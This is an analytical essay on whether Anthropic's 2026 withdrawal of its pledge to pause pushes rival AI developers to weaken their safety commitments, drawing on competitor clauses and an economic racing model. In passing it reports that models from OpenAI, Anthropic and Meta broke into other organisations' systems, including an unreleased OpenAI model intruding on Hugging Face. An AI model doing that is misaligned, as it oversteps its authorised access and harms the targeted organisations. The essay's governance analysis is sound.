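Mowshowitz points out that public anger was the only penalty for breaking the pledge. The first company to drop a pledge takes most of that anger, and the next can point to the first. Any developer can also use Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" as a defence, and Mowshowitz expects companies to use some version of it to justify almost any risk that would be costly to avoid.

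The damage to Anthropic's reputation is hard to measure. According to Mowshowitz, most mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning its core safety promises. The Future of Life Institute still ranked it first of the nine companies in July, so a competitor might conclude that the penalty was mild. But Anthropic was also standing up to the Pentagon at the time, and even Mowshowitz gave it credit for that. A company that dropped its pledge without such a fight might be judged more harshly.

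The trace here would be weaker published policies, with less criticism for each company that followed. Releases need not speed up at all.

The best reply is that developers could already loosen their commitments with little penalty, so they hardly need a rival's example before rewriting them. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, one week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity, and conceded in the safety report that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its own framework. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous, but Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler concluded that it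 was clear. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, a small sum for OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion.

The reply has a weakness. xAI and OpenAI stretched their rules without withdrawing them, perhaps because an open withdrawal would have looked worse. If so, Anthropic's example might lead companies to publicly cancel rules they would otherwise have breached quietly. Rivals' written policies would get weaker soon after February 2026, which would look like imitation, but the companies would be taking much the same risks as before.

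The penalty probably also depends on how much a company had promised. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking safety promises more than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety". If critics behave this way, Anthropic had more to lose than anyone else, and its rivals were never penalized much for promising less.

### The loss of a text to copy

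Anthropic wanted other developers to copy its safety framework and so start a "race to the top". It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. It also reports that some companies built classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the order of events supports it.

If companies copied the policy when it was strict, they may copy the looser version too. The change also weakens the position of safety staff at other companies. Before February 2026, those staff could ask their executives to match the industry's best-known policy, including its pause commitment.

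Copying of this kind should be visible in the wording of a rival's policy. The rival might separate what it will do alone from what it only recommends to the industry, or promise to delay only while it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 would be the obvious source for either change. If the outcome Williams and Freund particularly fear occurred, the copying would be selective, and the rival would drop its pause commitment without adopting a Risk Report in its place.

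Many companies, however, had few commitments to weaken. Some frameworks never had conditions for halting development, and the Future of Life Institute counts four of its nine companies (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) as having had no framework. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* says that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has a robust commitment against releasing models it judges highly dangerous. Mowshowitz sets out a related argument in Anthropic's favour, that the company went first so that others would follow, nobody did, and it was better to admit it. The claim that nobody followed is wrong about frameworks in general, but much closer to the truth about a strict promise to stop.

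Similar wording can also come from developers now writing for the same Californian law and the same European code. Their texts would tend to become more alike even if nobody at OpenAI or Google had read version 3.0.

Gallagher worries that rivals will copy the separate, thinner compliance document that Anthropic wrote for SB 53. If the most safety-conscious company treats the law as a chance to promise less, she writes, "the rest of the industry will follow". Anthropic published that document just before the law took effect and before version 3.0, so a competitor that now files a thin document with the state and keeps its detailed promises in a voluntary one would be copying Anthropic, but not its withdrawal.

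### What lawmakers come to expect

Karnofsky argues that legislators find it easier to require what companies have already agreed to do. Mowshowitz uses the same argument against him, because a company that commits to less gives lawmakers less to write into law. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says that under the early policy, companies were meant to show that if-then commitments were practical, which would make governments more likely to require them. After February 2026, a lobbyist can tell a legislator that even Anthropic found the promise to pause unworkable.

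The result would be softer rules, such as a bill that requires frameworks but no conditions for stopping. These rules would affect every developer, including those that never made a pledge, and would take longer to appear than a change in a company's policy.

On 20 March 2026, less than four weeks after the withdrawal, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. This seems to fit this section's view, but Anthropic had given an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy, so that climate preceded the withdrawal. Thomas also cites the change in political will in explaining why if-then commitments never became law. He adds that other companies adopted them only to a limited extent, and that nobody could sensibly set precise thresholds years in advance.

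The effect could also run the other way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, accused Anthropic of using its commitments to argue for a voluntary approach when governments were more willing to impose hard regulation. If he is right, the pledge was helping to hold off stricter laws, and withdrawing it leaves opponents of those laws with one less argument. One reader of Mowshowitz's post wrote that the episode showed why self-regulation would fail and why legislation was needed. The direction of this mechanism is the least certain of the four.

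### Retreating together without copying

In July 2024, nineteen months before the withdrawal, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher recounts their reasoning, training a frontier model costs so much that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that cut into returns. Even a company that starts out caring mainly about safety therefore has to act like a profit maximiser to keep their support.

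Critics of Anthropic often cite this prediction as a vindication, and it does describe February 2026 well. But it fits poorly with the case for imitation, because if the same pressure affects every developer, they will all retreat at around the same time without needing to copy one another.

Suppose investors lose patience with three companies in January. One finishes rewriting its policy in February, another in April and the last in June. The dates differ only because some companies took longer than others over the drafting, so the response ratio is zero, even though from outside it looks as if one company led and two followed.

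Some evidence suggests that developers were under shared pressure before the withdrawal. The AI Safety Newsletter treats Anthropic's decision as part of a trend in which frontier developers weaken their commitments "as profit incentives grow". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Chief executives who already think this would not need a competitor's example to weaken their own commitments.

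If other companies draft at a pace similar to Anthropic's, a thorough rewrite that one of them published in March or April 2026 must have begun before Anthropic's announcement. Thomas recalls that Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before it appeared, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months beforehand. A smaller change, such as deleting a sentence, takes less time than a thorough rewrite.

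Hermle and Leicht's account has its own difficulty with the release pause at Anthropic that Scripps News reported at the end of November 2026. Amodei described the company's steps as voluntary, so commercial pressure evidently leaves some room for choice. A common cause also doesn't rule out imitation. Commercial pressure may make several companies want to drop their pledges while each prefers not to be first, in which case Anthropic's move affects when they retreat. A rival that would have cancelled its pause commitment in December might instead do so six months earlier, in June. The withdrawal would then be responsible for only those six months of weaker commitment. This is probably the most plausible form of the imitation view, since it doesn't require anyone to have been sincere about pausing, but it implies much less damage than Mowshowitz fears.

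### Order, speed and wording

If the imitation view is right, rivals' policies should weaken only after 24 February 2026, or at least weaken faster after that date than before it. The companies whose promises most resembled Anthropic's should weaken theirs first, because they had the most to drop. An earlier retreat by a rival would be evidence that a common cause was behind the changes. It would also raise the possibility that Anthropic was following its rivals, as Kaplan's complaint about competitors more or less implies.

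How quickly rivals weaken their commitments should depend on the kind of change. A company could delete a pledge within weeks, while critics were still focused on Anthropic and would pay less attention to a second withdrawal. A full redraft modelled on version 3.0 might take until 2027 if the company started only after Anthropic published. Companies could shorten test periods at their next release, and changes to laws would come last.

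Wording may be the most informative of the three, if the borrowed phrases are specific to version 3.0 and do not appear in the statutes. If an executive named Anthropic as the reason, that would not settle the matter, because a company that had wanted to drop its pledge for a year would have every reason to name Anthropic too. Williams and Freund's word "excuse" allows for this, since people usually offer an excuse for something they already wanted to do. The case would be stronger if a developer had, until February 2026, publicly defended its promise to pause, and then dropped the promise despite facing no new commercial pressure that spring.

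## The view that the response depends on what replaces the commitment

A third view holds that rivals respond more to what replaces a commitment than to its withdrawal. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it made new promises in the same document, some of which depend on what competitors do. If a company drops a promise but commits to matching its most careful competitor, the others have some reason to maintain or raise their safety standards. If it keeps only a right to do as little as everyone else, they have a reason to lower them. The response ratio could therefore be positive, zero or negative, depending on the conditions each company has set for itself.

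Williams and Freund come closest to this view. They fear that rivals will use version 3.0 as an excuse, but hope that rivals will also adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps. They particularly welcome Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguards, which they think supports a "race to the top", and encourage other companies to make similar promises. Adopting Risk Reports might not take much extra work, since by their account the contents broadly resemble the reporting that California and the European code already call for.

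Any company that writes a safety framework has to choose a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes a fixed standard from one based on the risk a model adds to what already exists. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold a developer back if others proceed with weaker safeguards. The nuclear energy and transport industries also assess added risk, though GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* calls it unusual to measure that risk against one's competitors. One advantage of doing so is that a company can compare two risks even when it can't reliably estimate the probability of either.

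### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic listed its promises about competitors in Appendix A of version 3.0, and the three scenarios have kept the same wording through version 3.4.

| Scenario | What must be true | Evidence required | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is about to have one | Clear evidence about competitors | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
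| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Strong evidence about all of them | Yes, until it at least equals their overall reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could adopt it for no more than roughly what the competitor spent | Strong evidence about that competitor | Not necessarily; it promises a significant effort to match |

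When Anthropic is in the lead, it must be able to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, in line with its recommendations for the whole industry. But delaying a model uses up the lead that justifies the delay. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and considers a lead of under two months insignificant. It could hold a model back for about two months before the promise ended, whether or not the safeguards were ready. Leads of that size are realistic. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei thinks only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

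The scenario partly answers one criticism. Mowshowitz cites Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, for the view that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance will have largely failed if the company doesn't meet its own recommendations even while it is in the lead. Anthropic has promised to meet them when it leads, but only for highly capable models.

The promise about careful competitors binds Anthropic only if all competitors at the frontier are careful. Companies far behind the frontier don't count. If there were four competitors at the frontier, each with an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four did would be only about 41%, so Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them.

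Neither promise to delay applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic cited this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

The promise to adopt better safeguards isn't limited to highly capable models, so it could already apply. Even an expensive safeguard can qualify, because the test compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's. The promise is better suited to spreading a new classifier or monitoring method than a pause, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to delaying anything.

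The other two scenarios probably did not apply in the summer of 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's products and AI was significantly speeding up the company's research. Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of this research. To count as highly capable, a model would have to double the pace of AI progress as a whole, which is a harder test.

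Anthropic can also use competitors to justify taking more risk. When it defends a decision partly by citing dangers that other companies' models already pose, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic did not require its own safeguards to stay ahead of the weakest competitor's. The main check is that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval when the comparison plays a major role.

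Mowshowitz reads all of this as a plan of action, because Anthropic can change the text whenever it likes. That fairly describes the text's legal force, but a rival deciding how to respond would still want to know what Anthropic currently intends.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI had written a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's withdrawal, when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. The clause covers a case in which another frontier developer builds or releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and lacks safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions:

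1. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
2. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also says the company will share information to support its claim to be more protective. OpenAI says it included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom.

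Some critics thought the clause would start a race to the bottom. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, as saying that competitive pressure, not safety, really governed the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. They are right that the clause only lets OpenAI lower its requirements. It doesn't require OpenAI to restore them if the other developer improves. But the conditions are stricter than Marcus's remark suggests, and the judgement about overall risk could be a real obstacle to lowering them. That judgement would matter more for loss of control, where each developer's model is a separate danger, than for misuse.

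A careless competitor could also make OpenAI's ordinary pre-release review more lenient without anyone invoking the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own safety leaders, reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient before release. It considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose, including any public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not commit to announcing when this consideration changes its review, though it does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary.

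The terms of the clause gave OpenAI no new freedom on 24 February 2026. The clause applies when a competitor has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic had cancelled a promise about the future while keeping its existing safeguards. If Anthropic's decision led OpenAI to weaken its policy that spring, it must have done so in some other way, such as by reducing the damage to OpenAI's reputation, as people who expect developers to imitate each other would predict.

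It is unclear whether the clause will survive. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for the Californian and European rules and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. No replacement text appears to be public. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company has since argued for common standards, partly so that careful developers do not lose out to others. If every developer had to meet such standards, OpenAI would have less need of an exception for careless rivals.

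### Three firms on a ten-point scale

A simplified example shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose firms A, B and C all have safeguards at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Firm A then drops to 3 for reasons of its own and stays there.

One possible rule, which resembles OpenAI's clause, lets each firm lower its safeguards to one point above those of its least protective rival. B and C lower theirs as far as the rule allows, to 4. A has removed five points of protection, and B and C have removed eight between them. If every lost point adds the same risk, the response ratio is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6.

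Under a different rule, a stricter version of Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards, each firm must match its most protective rival. B and C then match each other and stay at 8, so the response ratio is zero. If A also follows the rule, it has to return to 8.

| Rule after A's drop | A | B | C | Points lost in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay one point above the least protective rival | 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
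| Same rule, but B and C keep a minimum of 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Same rule, but a law sets a minimum of 5 for everyone | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Match the most protective rival, with A refusing to follow | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Match the most protective rival, with A following | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Under the permissive rule, the legal minimum keeps the combined level of A, B and C six points higher. It stops A from falling the last two points, and because B and C set their levels by A's, each of them also stays two points higher. The response ratio falls only from 1.6 to about 1.3, so the ratio alone would not show most of the benefit. Under the matching rule, the same law would raise A from 3 to 5 and leave the others at 8.

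Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards is a voluntary minimum, so it protects against a decline in Anthropic's own safeguards but not in a competitor's. California's SB 53 does not set a legal minimum, because developers choose their own thresholds.

Safeguards don't fall all the way in this example, because B and C stop just above A and would fall further only if A did. The race to the bottom that Marcus predicted needs either a firm that keeps undercutting the others or firms that misjudge how their safeguards compare. Suppose that B and C each overrate their own safeguards by two points. B aims for 4, one point above A, but ends up at 2. C aims for 3, to stay above B, and ends up at 1. B then aims for 2 and ends up at 0, and C soon falls to 0 too. Both are now below A, though each believes it is more careful than its weakest rival.

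An inspector who enforced a minimum of 5 would stop all three firms at 5. If the firms measured their own compliance, B could be at 3 and believe it met the standard.

The matching rule has a weakness too, because it works only while some other firm remains at the top. Suppose instead that B and C had started at 6 and were moving up to A's level of 8. When A drops to 3, they have no higher level to match and stay at 6. This may be closer to Anthropic's position in February 2026, since other developers had modelled their frameworks on its policy. The harm would be the loss of improvements that rivals would otherwise have made, which a comparison of their policies before and after the withdrawal could easily miss.

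Real safeguards can't be measured on a single scale. One company may protect its model weights better while another has better monitoring, and each could sincerely claim to be ahead.

### What companies know about each other

Both companies' clauses require information that a competitor has little reason to share. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. OpenAI's clause requires it to confirm rigorously that other laboratories do not apply comparable standards. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI cited its own pause in training as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether they did.

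Capabilities are hard to compare as well. OpenAI wants to base shared limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because the test text is the company's internal code.

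If OpenAI can't find out what a competitor is doing, it can't properly invoke its clause, so its stated requirements remain in place. Anthropic, by contrast, has no duty to delay when it lacks that information. Besides informing the public, rivals' Risk Reports could therefore give Anthropic the evidence it needs for its promise about careful competitors to take effect, provided the rivals did not remove the most useful parts.

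Each company also makes these judgements itself. Anthropic, for example, decides whether a model is highly capable. On a closely related question, it argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the outside reviewers did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion, though they did not find that the risk was high. A company that can misjudge its own models can also misjudge a competitor's, about which it has far less information.

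Anthropic also has an incentive not to declare that it is in the lead, because it would then have to delay until it could show that its model was safe. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under the old policy. Version 3.0 does not require Anthropic to say publicly whether any of the three scenarios applies, so people outside the company might never learn that one of them had occurred.

OpenAI has a clause that lets it lower its safeguards when a competitor has poor ones, but it would have to announce that it was doing so for that reason, which would be embarrassing. It can more easily have its Safety Advisory Group take the competitor's model into account in an ordinary review, or interpret its rules generously, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

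### Whether anyone has used a clause

Neither company appears to have publicly invoked its clause, and their best-known decisions in the autumn of 2026 had other explanations.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was pausing training or holding back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Its competitor clause does not affect these decisions, since the clause only permits OpenAI to lower its requirements.

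Anthropic's six-week training delay in November looks more like something Appendix A might lead to. But Amodei said the company wanted to meet a higher standard, which fits the general freedom to pause that Anthropic had described in April better than it fits any of the three scenarios. Anthropic never promised to delay in order to match a competitor's safeguard, and Amodei gave a different reason, though the delay could be described that way because OpenAI had paused first.

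The clearest example of a company matching a rival's safeguard happened without a clause. In September, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything.

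The exchange supports the hopeful side of the third view, because one company made a new commitment and a close competitor promised to match it. It gives less support to the idea that written clauses are what lead rivals to match a commitment, since nothing obliged OpenAI to respond. Altman's reply also came after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. By then OpenAI had its own reasons to want more outside scrutiny, and it might have invited evaluators in even if Anthropic hadn't.

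## Do rivals match a competitor's speed or offset it?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has visibly used its competitor clause, so a company's response to a rival's withdrawal may depend less on its written policy than on what it gains by going faster. Several economists have modelled that gain, but their models leave out reputations, published policies and lawmakers. The models can therefore be used to test competitive pressure, but not the other ways a withdrawal might spread. They also give a rough idea of how large the response could be and what would reverse it.

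*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) addresses this question most closely. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares AI companies that race with companies that follow a common rule, and includes a case in which one company holds back while the others choose freely.

### Speed, shared danger and a prize

The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The lab chooses the share for capability research, *x*, once for the whole period, and customers get the rest.

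A lab finishes the takeoff sooner if it gives capability research a larger share of its compute. With a 50% share, it finishes in 18 months. Cutting the share to 25% delays the finish only to 22.1 months, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months whatever the lab does, so a slower lab has more hardware when it reaches the difficult later stages.

A lab risks a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI every month that it has a model of a given capability in use, and it takes on more risk when it trains a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the risk at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore helps if the extra knowledge lowers risk by more than the extra months of exposure raise it.

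Adding up the monthly danger over the whole period gives the *cumulative hazard*, H, which converts into a probability:

risk of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

When every lab's share is 50%, the industry's cumulative hazard, H, is 1.39 and the risk of a catastrophe is 75%. A catastrophe at any one lab ruins all of them. If the labs move at different speeds, H is the average of their individual hazards, so each of three labs contributes one third of its own hazard.

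The labs also compete for commercial leadership. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π. An early arrival improves a lab's probability of winning, *p*, without guaranteeing it. In the baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by 2.5. If the lab takes T months to finish, its payoff is

payoff = e^(−industry hazard) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

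The first factor is the probability that the industry avoids a catastrophe. The second discounts later rewards at a monthly rate of *r*, and the term in brackets is the lab's expected winnings. The formula excludes revenue from customers, which isolates the incentive to develop faster but leaves out the lab's current business.

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

The central quantity is Gan's *value of a month*, V, which is how much a lab's cumulative hazard falls if the lab takes one month longer.

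Suppose that one of N labs speeds up enough to arrive a month sooner. Its own cumulative hazard rises by V, but the industry's rises by only V/N. The lab gains *r* from the shorter wait. It also gains κ(N−1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize, where κ measures how strongly the contest rewards a lead and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own. The lab keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

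V/N = r + κ(N−1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a racing lab:

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---:|
| x | Share of a lab's compute that goes to capability research | 50% |
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate | 0.25% |
| B | Value of each lab's business if there is no catastrophe | 1 unit |
| Π | Extra value for the lab that wins | 3 units |
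| π | Prize's share of total value, Π ÷ (Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| κ | Sensitivity of the contest to a month's lead | 0.075 |
| V | Cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes | 8.3% at x = 50% |

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if V, the cumulative hazard that month removes, is at least that large. A V of 8.3% means a cut of 0.083 in cumulative hazard H, not a cut of 8.3 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe. In the baseline, V rises with the research share over the relevant range, so a lab that requires a higher V races faster.

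Of the 8.3%, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 from the contest.

If a common rule makes all three labs use the same share of their compute for capability research, they arrive together, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize however fast they go. The rule also makes each lab take the whole hazard into account. The labs then accept a month of delay whenever V is at least *r*, or 0.25%. The best common share for them is 0.06%, close to a complete halt in capability research. At that share, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

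### One lab holds back alone

Gan then holds one lab at 0.06% and lets its two rivals choose freely. They slow down too, from 50% to 35%. The industry's risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule.

This result doesn't fully support either side in the dispute over lone pauses. Anthropic feared that careless rivals would set the pace if it stopped, and in Gan's baseline the rivals do keep taking large risks. But displacement would require them to speed up in response to the pause, and they don't.

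The rivals slow down because their chances of winning improve. When the third lab takes 69 months, it has little chance of winning, and by Gan's formulas each of the other two has about a 49% chance of the prize, up from 33%. Each then has more to lose in a catastrophe, and another month's lead adds proportionately less to its expected winnings. This lowers the threshold for accepting one more month of delay from 8.3% to about 7.6%.

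If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have been about 61%. The lab's own restraint therefore accounts for roughly 14 of the 18 percentage points, and its rivals' reaction for the other 4. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule mainly because two thirds of the danger comes from the other labs.

Comparing probabilities of catastrophe also understates the lone lab's effect, because the same cut in cumulative hazard lowers the probability by less when the probability is high. One lab's restraint cuts cumulative hazard by about 41% as much as the common rule does, with about 33 percentage points coming from the lab itself and roughly 8 from its rivals.

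### The same case as a withdrawal

Gan does not model a lab that drops a commitment, but the published figures allow a rough calculation by reversing the case of one restrained lab. The intermediate step and response ratio below come from that calculation and do not appear in the paper.

In this scenario, the restrained lab starts at 0.06% and its rivals at 35%. The lab then withdraws its commitment and returns to 50%, after which the rivals adjust.

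| Stage | Withdrawing lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Cumulative hazard | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Commitment in force | 0.06% | 35% | 0.844 | 57% |
| Lab withdraws, rivals unchanged | 50% | 35% | 1.286 | 72% |
| Rivals have adjusted | 50% | 50% | 1.386 | 75% |

The cumulative hazards in the top and bottom rows come from −ln(1 − risk). The middle row needs one more step. At a common share of 0.06%, Gan's unrounded risk is 5.83%, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.060. At 50% it is 1.386. The withdrawing lab contributes a third of its own figure, so its return to full speed adds (1.386 − 0.060) ÷ 3, or 0.442. The remaining 0.100 is the rivals' reaction:

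response ratio = 0.100 ÷ 0.442 ≈ 0.2

The unrounded result is 0.23. Gan gives the 57% only to the nearest whole number, so the ratio could be anywhere between about 0.20 and 0.25, and it is probably near the top of that range given the reported 27%. Rivals would therefore imitate the withdrawing lab modestly, with each unit of risk it adds raising the total by slightly more than 1.2 units.

Cumulative hazard is a better basis for the ratio than percentage points because the labs' contributions to it add up, so the split between them is the same whichever moves first. In percentage points, the split depends on the order. If the rivals moved before the withdrawing lab, the risk would rise from 57% to 61% and then to 75%, and the rivals' share of the increase would look larger than it does in the table.

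The reversal assumes that the labs reach the same equilibrium they would have reached if none had ever held back. An equilibrium is a set of choices where no lab could do better by changing only its own. Gan checked numerically that the reported equilibria meet this definition but did not prove that they are the only ones. The assumption also overstates the position of a real company coming out of a long pause, which would restart behind its rivals.

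The calculation also describes a very large withdrawal. The figures are better read as comparing a future in which Anthropic stops for years with one in which it doesn't, because Anthropic did not jump from near zero to full speed in February 2026. That comparison would cover the long pause that Karnofsky feared, but not a six-week delay.

Rivals react less when the restraint is milder. If one lab holds its research share at 5%, its rivals slow from 50% to 44%, and if it chooses 10%, they slow to 46%. Reversing these cases, so that the lab abandons its restraint, gives response ratios of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, though rounding matters more for such small changes. The ratio shrinks as the withdrawing lab's starting speed gets closer to its rivals', and it can change sign when the speeds are equal.

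### When rivals would offset a withdrawal

Near equal speeds, Gan finds that rivals follow a lab's restraint only if

Π ÷ B > N(N−2)

If the prize is smaller than that relative to each lab's stake, the other labs speed up when one slows down. If the ratio is exactly that value, a small change in one lab's speed doesn't change the others' speeds.

The reason is that a rival's slowdown raises a lab's chance of winning. In a field of several evenly matched labs, each starts with a chance well below 50%, and a month's lead raises that chance most when it is near 50%. A lab whose chance has risen from 20% to 25% therefore gains more from another month's lead, which encourages it to speed up. But its expected winnings have also grown, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down. This second effect is stronger when the prize is large compared with the stake.

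With only two labs, each already has an even chance of winning, so neither has a marginal incentive to speed up. Any prize is then enough to make a lab follow its rival. With more than two labs, the prize has to be much larger.

In a withdrawal, one lab speeds up and the others' chances of winning fall, so the same condition separates imitation from offsetting:

| Labs | Rivals also speed up if the prize exceeds | The same threshold as a share of total value | Response if the prize is three times the stake |
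|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 0 × the stake | 0% | Speed up |
| 3 | 3 × the stake | 50% | None, for a small withdrawal |
| 4 | 8 × the stake | 67% | Slow down |
| 5 | 15 × the stake | 75% | Slow down |

The last column uses Gan's baseline prize. With that prize, however, four or five labs would already be racing at the model's 95% ceiling, and a small withdrawal would probably leave them there. They would begin to slow down only if something else had brought them below the ceiling.

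Gan's three labs are exactly at the threshold, because the baseline prize is three times the stake and N(N−2) is 3 when N is 3. A larger change still produces a reaction, which is why the rivals slowed to 35% when one lab nearly stopped. In this case, a lab has the strongest incentive to speed up when its chance of winning is exactly one third, so any large move by one lab in either direction weakens the others' incentive. Rivals speed up when a lab returns from a long halt to run level with them, but slow down a little when a lab that was already level pulls ahead.

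Anthropic's position in February 2026 looks more like the second case, because it was already among the leading developers and any extra speed would have put it further ahead. With Gan's baseline numbers, the response ratio would then be slightly below zero, which fits the no-response view better than the critics' fears. But if the prize were somewhat larger, or there were one fewer close competitor, the prediction would change to imitation.

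Nobody knows how large the prize is. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all count as close competitors, the winner would have to gain more than fifteen times each company's stake, meaning what it would own regardless of who wins. A prize that large seems unlikely when several AI companies can sell to the same customers, but people who think the first company to automate its own research will dominate the economy might well expect a larger one. Stock market values don't reveal the size of the prize, because they combine the stake with the chance of winning. A company worth 2 units could have a stake of 1 and a one-in-three chance of winning 3 more, or a stake of 2 and no prize to win.

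*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes the direction of the response rather than deriving it. It models two firms and assumes that a rival's progress never reduces, and may increase, a firm's proportional gain from its own progress. Gan derives the same direction for two firms, but the assumption would be much less safe for five.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's response to its rival also depends on the level of danger. While the risk is low compared with the profits from better technology, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, it wants to stop if its rival stops, but otherwise it wants to continue. Rivals could therefore ignore a commitment for years and begin to care about it just as the danger became serious. The model can't be used to study withdrawal from a commitment directly, because a firm that stops developing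 can never restart.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the main inputs from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group supposes a takeoff lasting a year and a half among three companies. It puts the risk at 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors hold the companies to a risk limit. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to keep AI under control.

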